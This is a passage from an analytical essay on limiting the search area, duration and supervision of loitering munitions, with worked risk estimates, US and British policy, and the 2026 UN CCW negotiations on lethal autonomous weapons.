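Here N(v) is the number of vehicles, N(p) is the number of payloads they carry, and the last person is a safety officer. One munition with one payload needs three people. Twenty such munitions need 20 + 20 + 1 = 41, whereas WB Group advertises a single operator for ten munitions. Murphy and Burke studied unarmed robots, so the formula may require too many people for a munition that flies itself and only occasionally needs an operator's input. Still, the formula suggests that armies reduce crews partly by reducing supervision.

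Renewed authorisation is a compromise between watching the whole flight and not watching at all. The munition searches for a set interval, say 30 minutes, then stops unless it receives fresh permission. This may be possible where continuous video is not, because the radio link only has to carry a short message at known times. The commander must also reconsider whether the tanks are still there, and can refuse permission if a patrol has reported that they have left.

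Renewing a munition's authorization to search is pointless if nobody has learned anything since the last renewal. A commander with twelve munitions in the air may renew them all out of habit, so records should show what new information each renewal relied on. Silence must also count as a refusal, so that a jammed link ends the mission. Otherwise, the munition would keep searching when nobody could stop it.

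### When a limit runs out

Boulanin and colleagues describe fail-safe mechanisms that users can set before launch, so that the munition stops, destroys itself or returns to a chosen place if it runs out of time, leaves its area or malfunctions. These mechanisms enforce the limits on time and place, but they do not prevent the munition from attacking something it has wrongly identified as a target within those limits.

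The fault that a fail-safe is meant to guard against can also affect the fail-safe itself. If jamming has shifted the munition's estimated position, a boundary check may find that the munition is still inside the boundary and do nothing. A timer is less vulnerable to this fault because it does not depend on position. It is sensible to let either the boundary check or the timer end the search.

When a munition self-destructs, its fragments can kill or injure people if they fall on a village, and if the mechanism fails, civilians may find a live warhead. Deactivation without an explosion avoids the danger from fragments but leaves the wreck and its explosive on the ground. The CBU-105's record in Yemen shows that failure rates in the field can differ greatly from the advertised rate, so counts of unexploded munitions should come from clearance teams as well as the manufacturer. Both methods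 also cost the army the price of each munition that ends its flight without a target.

### The limits compared on one mission

The earlier two-hour mission over 100 square kilometres, with no tank present, allows a rough comparison. The area starts with 2 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, 1 more per square kilometre arrives every hour, and the weapon mistakes 0.5% of these vehicles for tanks. All these inputs are invented. The exposure formula gives the following results for a single munition.

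| Change to the mission | Expected false matches left | Chance of a wrong strike |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | about 86% |
| Loiter time halved to one hour | 1.5 | about 78% |
| Commander refuses renewal after 30 minutes | 1.25 | about 71% |
| Search area halved to 50 km² | 1 | about 63% |
| Barriers stop any more vehicles from entering | 1 | about 63% |
| Stricter profile, with an error rate of 0.1% | 0.4 | about 33% |
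| Operator stops 80% of false matches | 0.4 | about 33% |
| 10 km² for 30 minutes | 0.125 | about 12% |

This ranking depends on the inputs. An operator reduces the risk more than halving the area does only if they stop more than half of the false matches, and they would have to stop about 94% to equal the small, short search. In the earlier example with the blurred picture, the operator approved 80% of the civilian vehicles and so stopped only 20% of the false matches. The risk would then be about 80%, and halving the area would be better.

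In this formula, halving the time never does better than halving the area, because a shorter search still includes the vehicles that were there at the start. The two do about equally well if almost all the traffic arrives during the search, as it might on a main road through empty country. The formula also leaves out one advantage of a short search, which is that the tanks have less time to leave.

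Each limit can also make the munition less likely to find and strike a tank, which the percentages don't measure. If a tank is equally likely to be anywhere in the 100 square kilometres, a search of 10 square kilometres has only a 10% chance of including it. The stricter profile in the earlier example recognised 60% of tanks instead of 80%. With an operator, the munition can still search the whole area as long as the link works, but a risk of 33% is far too high over a populated valley. Combining limits lowers the risk further, to about 18% with half the area and the same operator, and to about 2.5% with that operator and the 30-minute search of 10 square kilometres.

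### Checking afterwards

Most of the records in the first table belong to the army that launched the munition. Investigators who have only a crater know where the weapon struck, but not where it was allowed to strike, when it began searching or whether anyone approved the target. A burnt-out car 2 kilometres from the nearest tank might be well inside the authorised area.

In his CNAS paper, Work says armies should investigate every unintended attack on non-combatants. The possible causes he lists include faulty design, inadequate testing, poor training, wrong intelligence, misidentification, malfunction and enemy interference. A vehicle's wreckage might not show which of these was responsible, so investigators would also need the mission file, the software, and any pictures and commands sent over the link.

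An army could make its records more credible by giving an office outside the chain of command a sealed copy of the mission file before launch. If the commander later claimed to have set a smaller search area, the copy would show the original one. It would not prove that the munition stayed within the limits in the file. Investigators could check this by having the munition send its position at intervals while it has a link, or by comparing the planned boundary with the locations of many strikes.

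Some limits need much less judgement to check than others. Staff can check whether a search lasted longer than 30 minutes by comparing two times, but their judgement that no civilians were present depends on how good their pictures were and how carefully they looked. Secrecy makes all the limits harder for outsiders to check, because an army at war will not publish where its munitions search, and may not do so for years afterwards.

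Even a wealthy military may lack firm plans for this kind of follow-up. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, which include tools that identify targets. Three of the ten project officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their projects' requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, which come from a memo and are not binding.

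Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that the office responsible had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of 64 planned measures were still incomplete in April. The ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and monitoring software is a different task from recording a strike. Still, a team that does not know whether anyone will monitor its software in use has probably not arranged to preserve each mission's settings.

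### American and British policy

Work's CNAS paper reports that the American military has restricted autonomous weapons to specific classes of target and limited the area and duration of their searches. The Pentagon's 2012 directive required such weapons to stay within the time frame that the commander and operator intended. The version that took effect on 25 January 2023 also requires them to stay within the intended geographic area.

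This wording makes the commander's intention the standard. A munition can search 100 square kilometres for two hours and still comply, as long as the commander intended it to. One that was meant to stay within 1 square kilometre does not comply if it strays outside. The clause protects against weapons that exceed their orders, but it does little about orders that are too broad. Limits on those orders have to come from the law of war, the weapon's legal review and the senior officials who approve or reject new kinds of autonomous weapon.

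Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the new directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and procedures for these weapons, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. It also found that the directive had not radically changed the 2012 policy.

The directive may soon change. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update by 3 September and, according to CSIS, a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July. No new version seems to have become public by the end of October, so the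 2023 text apparently remains in force.

American targeting doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, while warning of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts can be accurate, since the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing the present, but it is unclear which a commander planning a search next year should follow.

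The British Ministry of Defence's June 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can exercise this control by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits on its operation beforehand. An unsupervised search could therefore satisfy the policy if its area and duration suited the circumstances. Like the American directive, the British statement leaves the numerical limits to those who plan the mission.

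### Fixed ceilings or limits for each mission

A state could instead set numerical limits in its own rules, or states could agree on them in a treaty. Suppose a rule banned any unsupervised search of more than 10 square kilometres or 30 minutes. Engineers could build these limits into the weapon, officers could learn them quickly, and investigators with access to the mission file would need no expertise to find a breach.

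But the same ceiling would be too strict for a desert and too loose for a town. It would forbid the two-hour search of 100 square kilometres in the earlier desert example, which carried a risk of only 1%. In a town with 200 vehicles per square kilometre and another 100 entering each square kilometre every hour, it would permit a search that encountered 10 × (200 + 50) = 2,500 civilian vehicles. The expected number of false matches would be 12.5, and a wrong strike would be practically certain if no tank was there.

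A limit on the expected number of civilian vehicles would follow the risk more closely. With an error rate of 0.5%, a limit of 20 vehicles keeps the chance of a wrong strike just under 10%. At the start of a search, that limit allows a search area of 10 square kilometres in the quiet countryside and a tenth of a square kilometre in the town. But the army would supply the traffic estimate. A staff officer who wanted the mission to go ahead could choose the lowest plausible figure, and to show that it was too low, an investigator would have to reconstruct one morning's traffic months later.

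That weakness is the best argument for fixed numbers. The staff could estimate the risk of the earlier half-hour mission at anywhere from 1.5% to 59%, depending on which plausible inputs they chose, so a limit that depends wholly on their estimate may not restrain them much. A fixed ceiling stays the same whichever inputs they choose. Its main danger is that commanders start to treat it as permission and stop asking whether the particular place is safe.

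It therefore makes sense to set a fixed ceiling and require a commander to set tighter limits for each mission. States could set separate ceilings for open desert, farmland and towns, and might set the ceiling for towns at zero for unsupervised searches. Someone would still have to decide where farmland ends and a town begins, but a map from before the mission gives investigators more evidence than an estimate of passing traffic. This is compatible with Boulanin and colleagues' finding that no single combination of controls suits every situation, since the ceiling would not be the only control.

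### Do tight limits defeat the purpose?

Armies want munitions that search because they do not know exactly where the tank is. Suppose a tank can drive at 20 kilometres an hour in any direction. Six minutes after a scout saw it, it could be anywhere within 2 kilometres of that spot, an area of about 13 square kilometres. After half an hour it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. A search limited to 10 square kilometres would cover about 3% of that area. Rivers and woods will rule out some of that ground, but a commander could fairly object that such a limit gives the munition little chance of finding the tank.

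Work's objection about a return to unguided weapons also applies to tight limits. He writes in his CNAS paper that half the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their target. According to an analysis he cites, misidentified targets caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and people made most of those mistakes. Requiring an operator's approval therefore does not guarantee a correct decision.

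The Afghan figures show that people misidentify targets, but an unsupervised search over the same ground might not have made fewer mistakes. Unguided bombs are also rarely the only alternative today. An army may be able to send a reconnaissance drone first, or have an operator mark the tank before the link fails and leave only the last seconds of flight to the software.

The growing circle is another reason for tight limits. If scouts report quickly and the munition is already close by, the commander needs to search only 13 square kilometres, and the information about civilians there is six minutes old. After half an hour, the search area is 25 times as large and the information is five times as old. A tight limit would end the mission at about the time the commander could no longer say what the munition was likely to hit.

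Some missions would still be lost, especially when the target report is old, jamming blocks every link and no drone can get through to look. The Pentagon accepted such a loss when it decided not to field LOCAAS. A brigade about to be overrun might not accept it, and if the ground ahead were empty of civilians, a commander could justify searching well over 10 square kilometres. If families were still on the road, the same search would endanger them to attack tanks that may already have left.

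## What states have agreed at the United Nations talks

For more than ten years, states have discussed in Geneva whether to write limits like these into an international text. They meet under the CCW, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. In 2023 the members asked a group of governmental experts to formulate elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not settle whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its elements on 4 September 2026 (strictly, early on the 5th, because the chair had proposed stopping the clock). According to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the text is non-binding but could lead to treaty negotiations.

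### The December 2025 draft

The group's working draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covered most of the limits that Boulanin and colleagues proposed. Under the draft, states should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the scale of the operation, including the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements.

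A separate item would have had states confine the weapon to "a defined perimeter" and use it only against "military objects". Other items covered deactivating the weapon in time or having it destroy or disable itself, and preventing it from significantly changing its own mission parameters.

The draft set no numerical limits on area or duration. A commander could have met its wording on both by drawing a perimeter around 100 square kilometres and setting a timer for two hours, provided that someone could still anticipate and control the effects. The draft also used "should" for all these measures, so a state that ignored them would have broken no rule even if the draft had become the final text.

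The draft worded its prohibitions more strongly. One of them banned the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law of war requires in the circumstances. A lawyer who wanted to stop the two-hour search would start with this prohibition, but because it refers to existing law, it may add little to the commander's obligations.

No state had accepted any of this as final in December. The group called its agreement on the wording provisional and worked on the understanding that no part of the text had reached consensus until all of it had. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group had already said in its 2023 report that states should adopt the limits on target types, duration and scope.

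### Which limits survived

The final report, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is the only authority on what states adopted. Public statements describe its control measures in general terms. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented the report about a week later at a meeting to prepare the Review Conference. According to the automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), he said the elements specify how people exercise control and judgement. He did not mention area, duration or the number of strikes.

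The limits on scale were probably still in the draft that the chair circulated in July. The ICRC reviewed that draft in August and named two serious omissions. Neither concerned area or time, although the ICRC has wanted limits on both since 2021. On 3 September the chair described one measure in the next draft as "in essence, in line with the language of the 2023 report", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He may have meant the limits on scale, but the machine-made transcript apparently omits the letter of the sub-paragraph.

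Delegates then rewrote parts of the text for another day and a half. After the report's adoption, Panama regretted that it lacked some measures on how to apply human judgement and control in practice, but did not say which. The four limits on scale may therefore have been kept, changed or removed, and citing them as agreed would require checking the report's paragraphs on human control.

| Provision in the December draft | Force in the draft | What statements since then indicate |
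|---|---|---|
| Limit target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements | States should | Probably still in the July draft; fate in the adopted text unconfirmed |
| Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter | States should | Unconfirmed; may have gone by July |
| Use it only against military objects | States should | Gone by July, according to the ICRC |
| Stop the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters | States should | France counts limits on such changes among the missing elements |
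| Deactivate it in time, or have it destroy or disable itself | States should | Unconfirmed |
| Do not make, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | States shall | The chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |
| Do not use a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires | Prohibited | In the July draft; the adopted text still restricts systems that cannot comply, according to Human Rights Watch |

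It is unclear whether the July draft still includes the perimeter. The December draft listed five measures for human control, one of which covered both the perimeter and the restriction to military objects. The ICRC refers to four measures in the July draft. The chair may have removed that whole measure, or may have moved the perimeter elsewhere.

Italy's delegate told the preparatory meeting that people exercise the agreed judgement and control "directly or indirectly". If that is a fair summary, the 2026 elements do not require an operator to watch the munition as it searches. A commander could exercise indirect control by setting the area and time of the search before launch, much as British policy already allows.

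### Two orders under paragraph 25

The elements apply only to weapons that fit the description in paragraph 25. Aurel Sari quotes its opening words in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Under this description, a lethal autonomous weapon system is a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by an operator. The engagement must also be one that "results in loss of life".

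A munition built to destroy tanks fits this description because a tank usually has a crew. Its maker could not avoid the description by saying the weapon is meant for vehicles. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair recorded that a weapon's purpose and primary function are irrelevant, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on them.

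How the commander defines the target can make a difference. Suppose scouts have photographed four tanks at a ford, and the commander orders, "Strike this tank formation, which we have identified." Another commander, who has only a map and a report that the enemy is nearby, orders, "Strike any tank in this area." In both cases, the munition chooses which tank it hits.

Paragraph 25 treats a "specific group of targets" differently from a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The chair explained that a specific group is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, and gave a particular formation as an example. The four tanks at the ford are such a group. But if people specify only a category, as in the order to strike any tank in the area, and the system determines which objects within it to strike, the weapon remains an autonomous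 weapon system.

The chair's explanation is the clearest public guide to the phrase, although he gave it some hours before the adoption and the United Nations does not treat the transcript as an official record. The chair suggested the word "specific" in August, and one delegation said on 31 August that it might make the text more precise, according to an excerpt from another United Nations transcript. The word probably matters a great deal, because without it a commander could have called all the tanks in a valley a group.

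The Pentagon drew a similar distinction when it classed the CBU-105 as semi-autonomous because a person had chosen the group of vehicles. This distinction works well for a bomb whose warheads search for seconds, but less well for a loitering munition, because that group can leave and other tanks can arrive while the munition is circling.

In the earlier example, the circle in which a moving tank could be grew from about 13 square kilometres after six minutes to 314 after half an hour. Suppose the surrounding country contains an average of one other enemy tank per 20 square kilometres. The smaller circle would then hold an average of 0.6 other tanks, so the four identified ones would make up about 86% of the total. The larger circle would hold about 16 others, so the identified tanks would make up only 20%. Having a munition search the whole larger circle would in practice be the same as giving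 the order to strike any tank in the area, even though the commander had named a formation.

Commanders could also describe a formation loosely. "The armoured brigade in this valley" implies that people have identified the target, though the staff may have seen only three of its vehicles. A sensible test would be whether the staff could have marked each vehicle on a recent picture, and whether the munition can tell those vehicles from others of the same type.

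Another difficulty is that paragraph 25 applies to weapons based on what they can do. A munition that can search for any tank still has that ability when its commander orders it to attack a specific formation. The chair said that the parts of the paragraph must be read together, but this does not make clear whether the order or the capability decides such a case. States that want to keep a weapon outside the scope of the elements will presumably cite the order.

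Sari also criticises the paragraph for replacing "functionally integrated", the phrase earlier drafts used to describe the combination, with "operating together". The earlier wording would have covered only components with a meaningful link to the weapon. It would have excluded, in Sari's example, a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The chair maintained that the meaning was the same, but Sari doubts this because sensors and computers in a military network can work together in changing combinations.

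On a literal reading, a reconnaissance drone might count as part of an autonomous weapon because its pictures could help a munition find a tank. Sari suggests that states might then have to include such equipment in their legal reviews of new weapons, and says it is unclear whether the group intended this. A broader review could be useful because a bad picture from the drone can cause a mistaken strike, but it would be hard to finish reviewing every sensor that might someday supply data to a weapon.

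### What came out in the last days

On 3 September the chair removed the paragraph against states manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. He said some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Switzerland warned against further dilution and called the remaining text the minimum basis for moving forward.

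States cut more from the text on the final day. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. According to this account, the adopted text no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also covers only international humanitarian law, whereas the earlier text covered all international law.

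IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* describes a Washington Post investigation of the negotiations, which relied on documents and three people familiar with the closed meeting. These people said that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text after officials had switched off the cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. The two governments did not respond to the Post's questions. Austria, which supports binding rules, complained publicly that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

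The accounts agree about the requirement for predictability and reliability. The July draft would have required states to ensure that a weapon identified, selected and engaged targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way. Some delegations objected that the terms were not agreed in the law of war and had no shared interpretation, and on 3 September the chair added definitions to try to address this. States could have agreed on a definition, although the objection has some force because even researchers distinguish between technical and operational predictability. Without the requirement, an army has one less reason to find out, before it buys a munition, how the weapon behaves in conditions such as rain over farmland.

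The Post also reports that a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack was removed. If it had covered every individual target, this requirement would have ended autonomous engagement, but it probably did not go that far. The December draft described these weapons as acting without an operator's intervention, and required only that a human assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the weapon's targeting functions. A commander might have made that assessment before launch. The provision may have become stricter during 2026, or the newspaper may have shortened it.

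### The ICRC's proposal and tanks

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which made recommendations for the final session, the ICRC accepted the July draft as a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations but wanted two additions.

The first would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful harm to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears their use by police, criminals and armed groups. The UN human rights office raised a similar concern about armed groups and criminal organisations, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

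The second addition would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The ICRC's examples include tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. A munition that targeted only tanks could therefore remain legal under both additions, even if the strike was likely to kill someone, because its target profile would describe the vehicle. It would be illegal if the profile also covered soldiers walking beside the tank. An army could not use it against supply lorries without an operator's approval, even if the army knew that some were carrying shells.

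The ICRC argues that lorries and buses are riskier targets than tanks because their status can change. A bus may carry soldiers in the morning and return to civilian use before the munition arrives. A tank's status is less likely to change, though the ICRC claims only that the risk is significantly lower. An order to strike any tank in a valley would satisfy the restriction on targets, but the software could still mistake a lorry for a tank, so limits on area and time would also be needed.

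The ICRC says that earlier drafts, including the December one, already contained this second addition. But the December draft used the words "military objects", which could also describe a civilian lorry while it carries shells. The ICRC's wording would exclude such a lorry.

### Who wants binding rules

By September, 76 states supported negotiations, and 70 of them were members of the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch. Those 70 states are about 55% of the CCW's members. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. An instrument can be a political declaration, so some of the 163 may not want a treaty.

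Supporters of a treaty argue that states have discussed the issue long enough. Austria told the preparatory meeting that another mandate only to discuss it would not resolve the remaining disagreements, and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

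Russia answered that existing law applies fully and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or bans. It also said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war. That is plausible for some missions, as in the earlier comparison with artillery, but it doesn't follow that a commander needs no limit on the search. Russia also said that each state should decide how people control these weapons. Each army would then decide how large an area the weapon searches, how long it flies and what role the operator has.

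The United States was less dismissive in public. Its delegate praised the agreed definition and the paragraphs on human judgement, and called for a mandate of several years with more meeting time, so that experts could work out how existing rules apply to the weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new review. The United States also wants states to share information voluntarily about their practice. The Straits Times reports that both the United States and Russia favour national guidelines over binding international rules, and that the United States sought flexibility on human judgement. Negotiators could also settle the open technical questions while drafting a treaty.

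Turkey stated the most detailed reservations. It said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, and that the word "must" in the elements only reflects obligations each state already has. It also said human control does not mean constant direct control in every phase, and it accepts autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. On this reading, a commander who orders a strike on any tank in an area has already exercised control by approving the area. Turkey also does not want the text to hinder its industry or require it to share source code or training data.

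Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) names Israel among the opponents of binding rules but gives no reasons for Israel's position. Israeli companies make several of the munitions described earlier, so the country has an obvious commercial and military interest. India asked for enough time to deliberate further and warned against stigmatising new technology.

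### The two-year mandate of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. According to Cyprus Mail, some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words.

States agreed that the group of governmental experts would work on an instrument for two years. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the group is also to recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. A protocol therefore remains possible, but states have not instructed the group to produce one. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument.

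Participants settled on "develop" as the main verb in the mandate because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", the conference's Swiss president said, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also used the word "elaborate" to describe the task. The conference's final document has the exact wording. States that want no treaty can argue that developing a text is different from negotiating one, while supporters can reply that drafting a text together looks much the same whatever they call it.

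Nakamitsu called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told reporters the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

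The mandate improves on the previous one, which allowed the experts only to formulate elements. Its weakness is that the group needs consensus on both the contents and the legal nature of a text, so Russia and the United States can block a binding one in 2028, as they could in 2026. In the meantime, commanders using these munitions have no new international limits to observe.

### Talks outside the CCW

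Some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to start a separate process, in which participants could adopt a treaty without the agreement of every CCW member. States negotiated the Convention on Cluster Munitions this way and were able to set precise conditions, such as a maximum number of submunitions.

South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the talks out of the CCW. It argued that the CCW brings together states with different security interests and capabilities, and that parallel forums could deepen their divisions. South Korea and India also warned against fragmenting the talks. Russia, which benefits from having a veto in the CCW, called discussion elsewhere counterproductive.

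The cluster munitions treaty also shows the drawback of leaving the CCW, because several of the states that make or use loitering munitions never joined the treaty. Those states could also refuse a CCW protocol, but they would have helped write it, which might make them more likely to accept it. Supporters of a treaty have to weigh that chance against the risk that two more years of consensus talks produce a text with no firm limit on where a munition may search or for how long.
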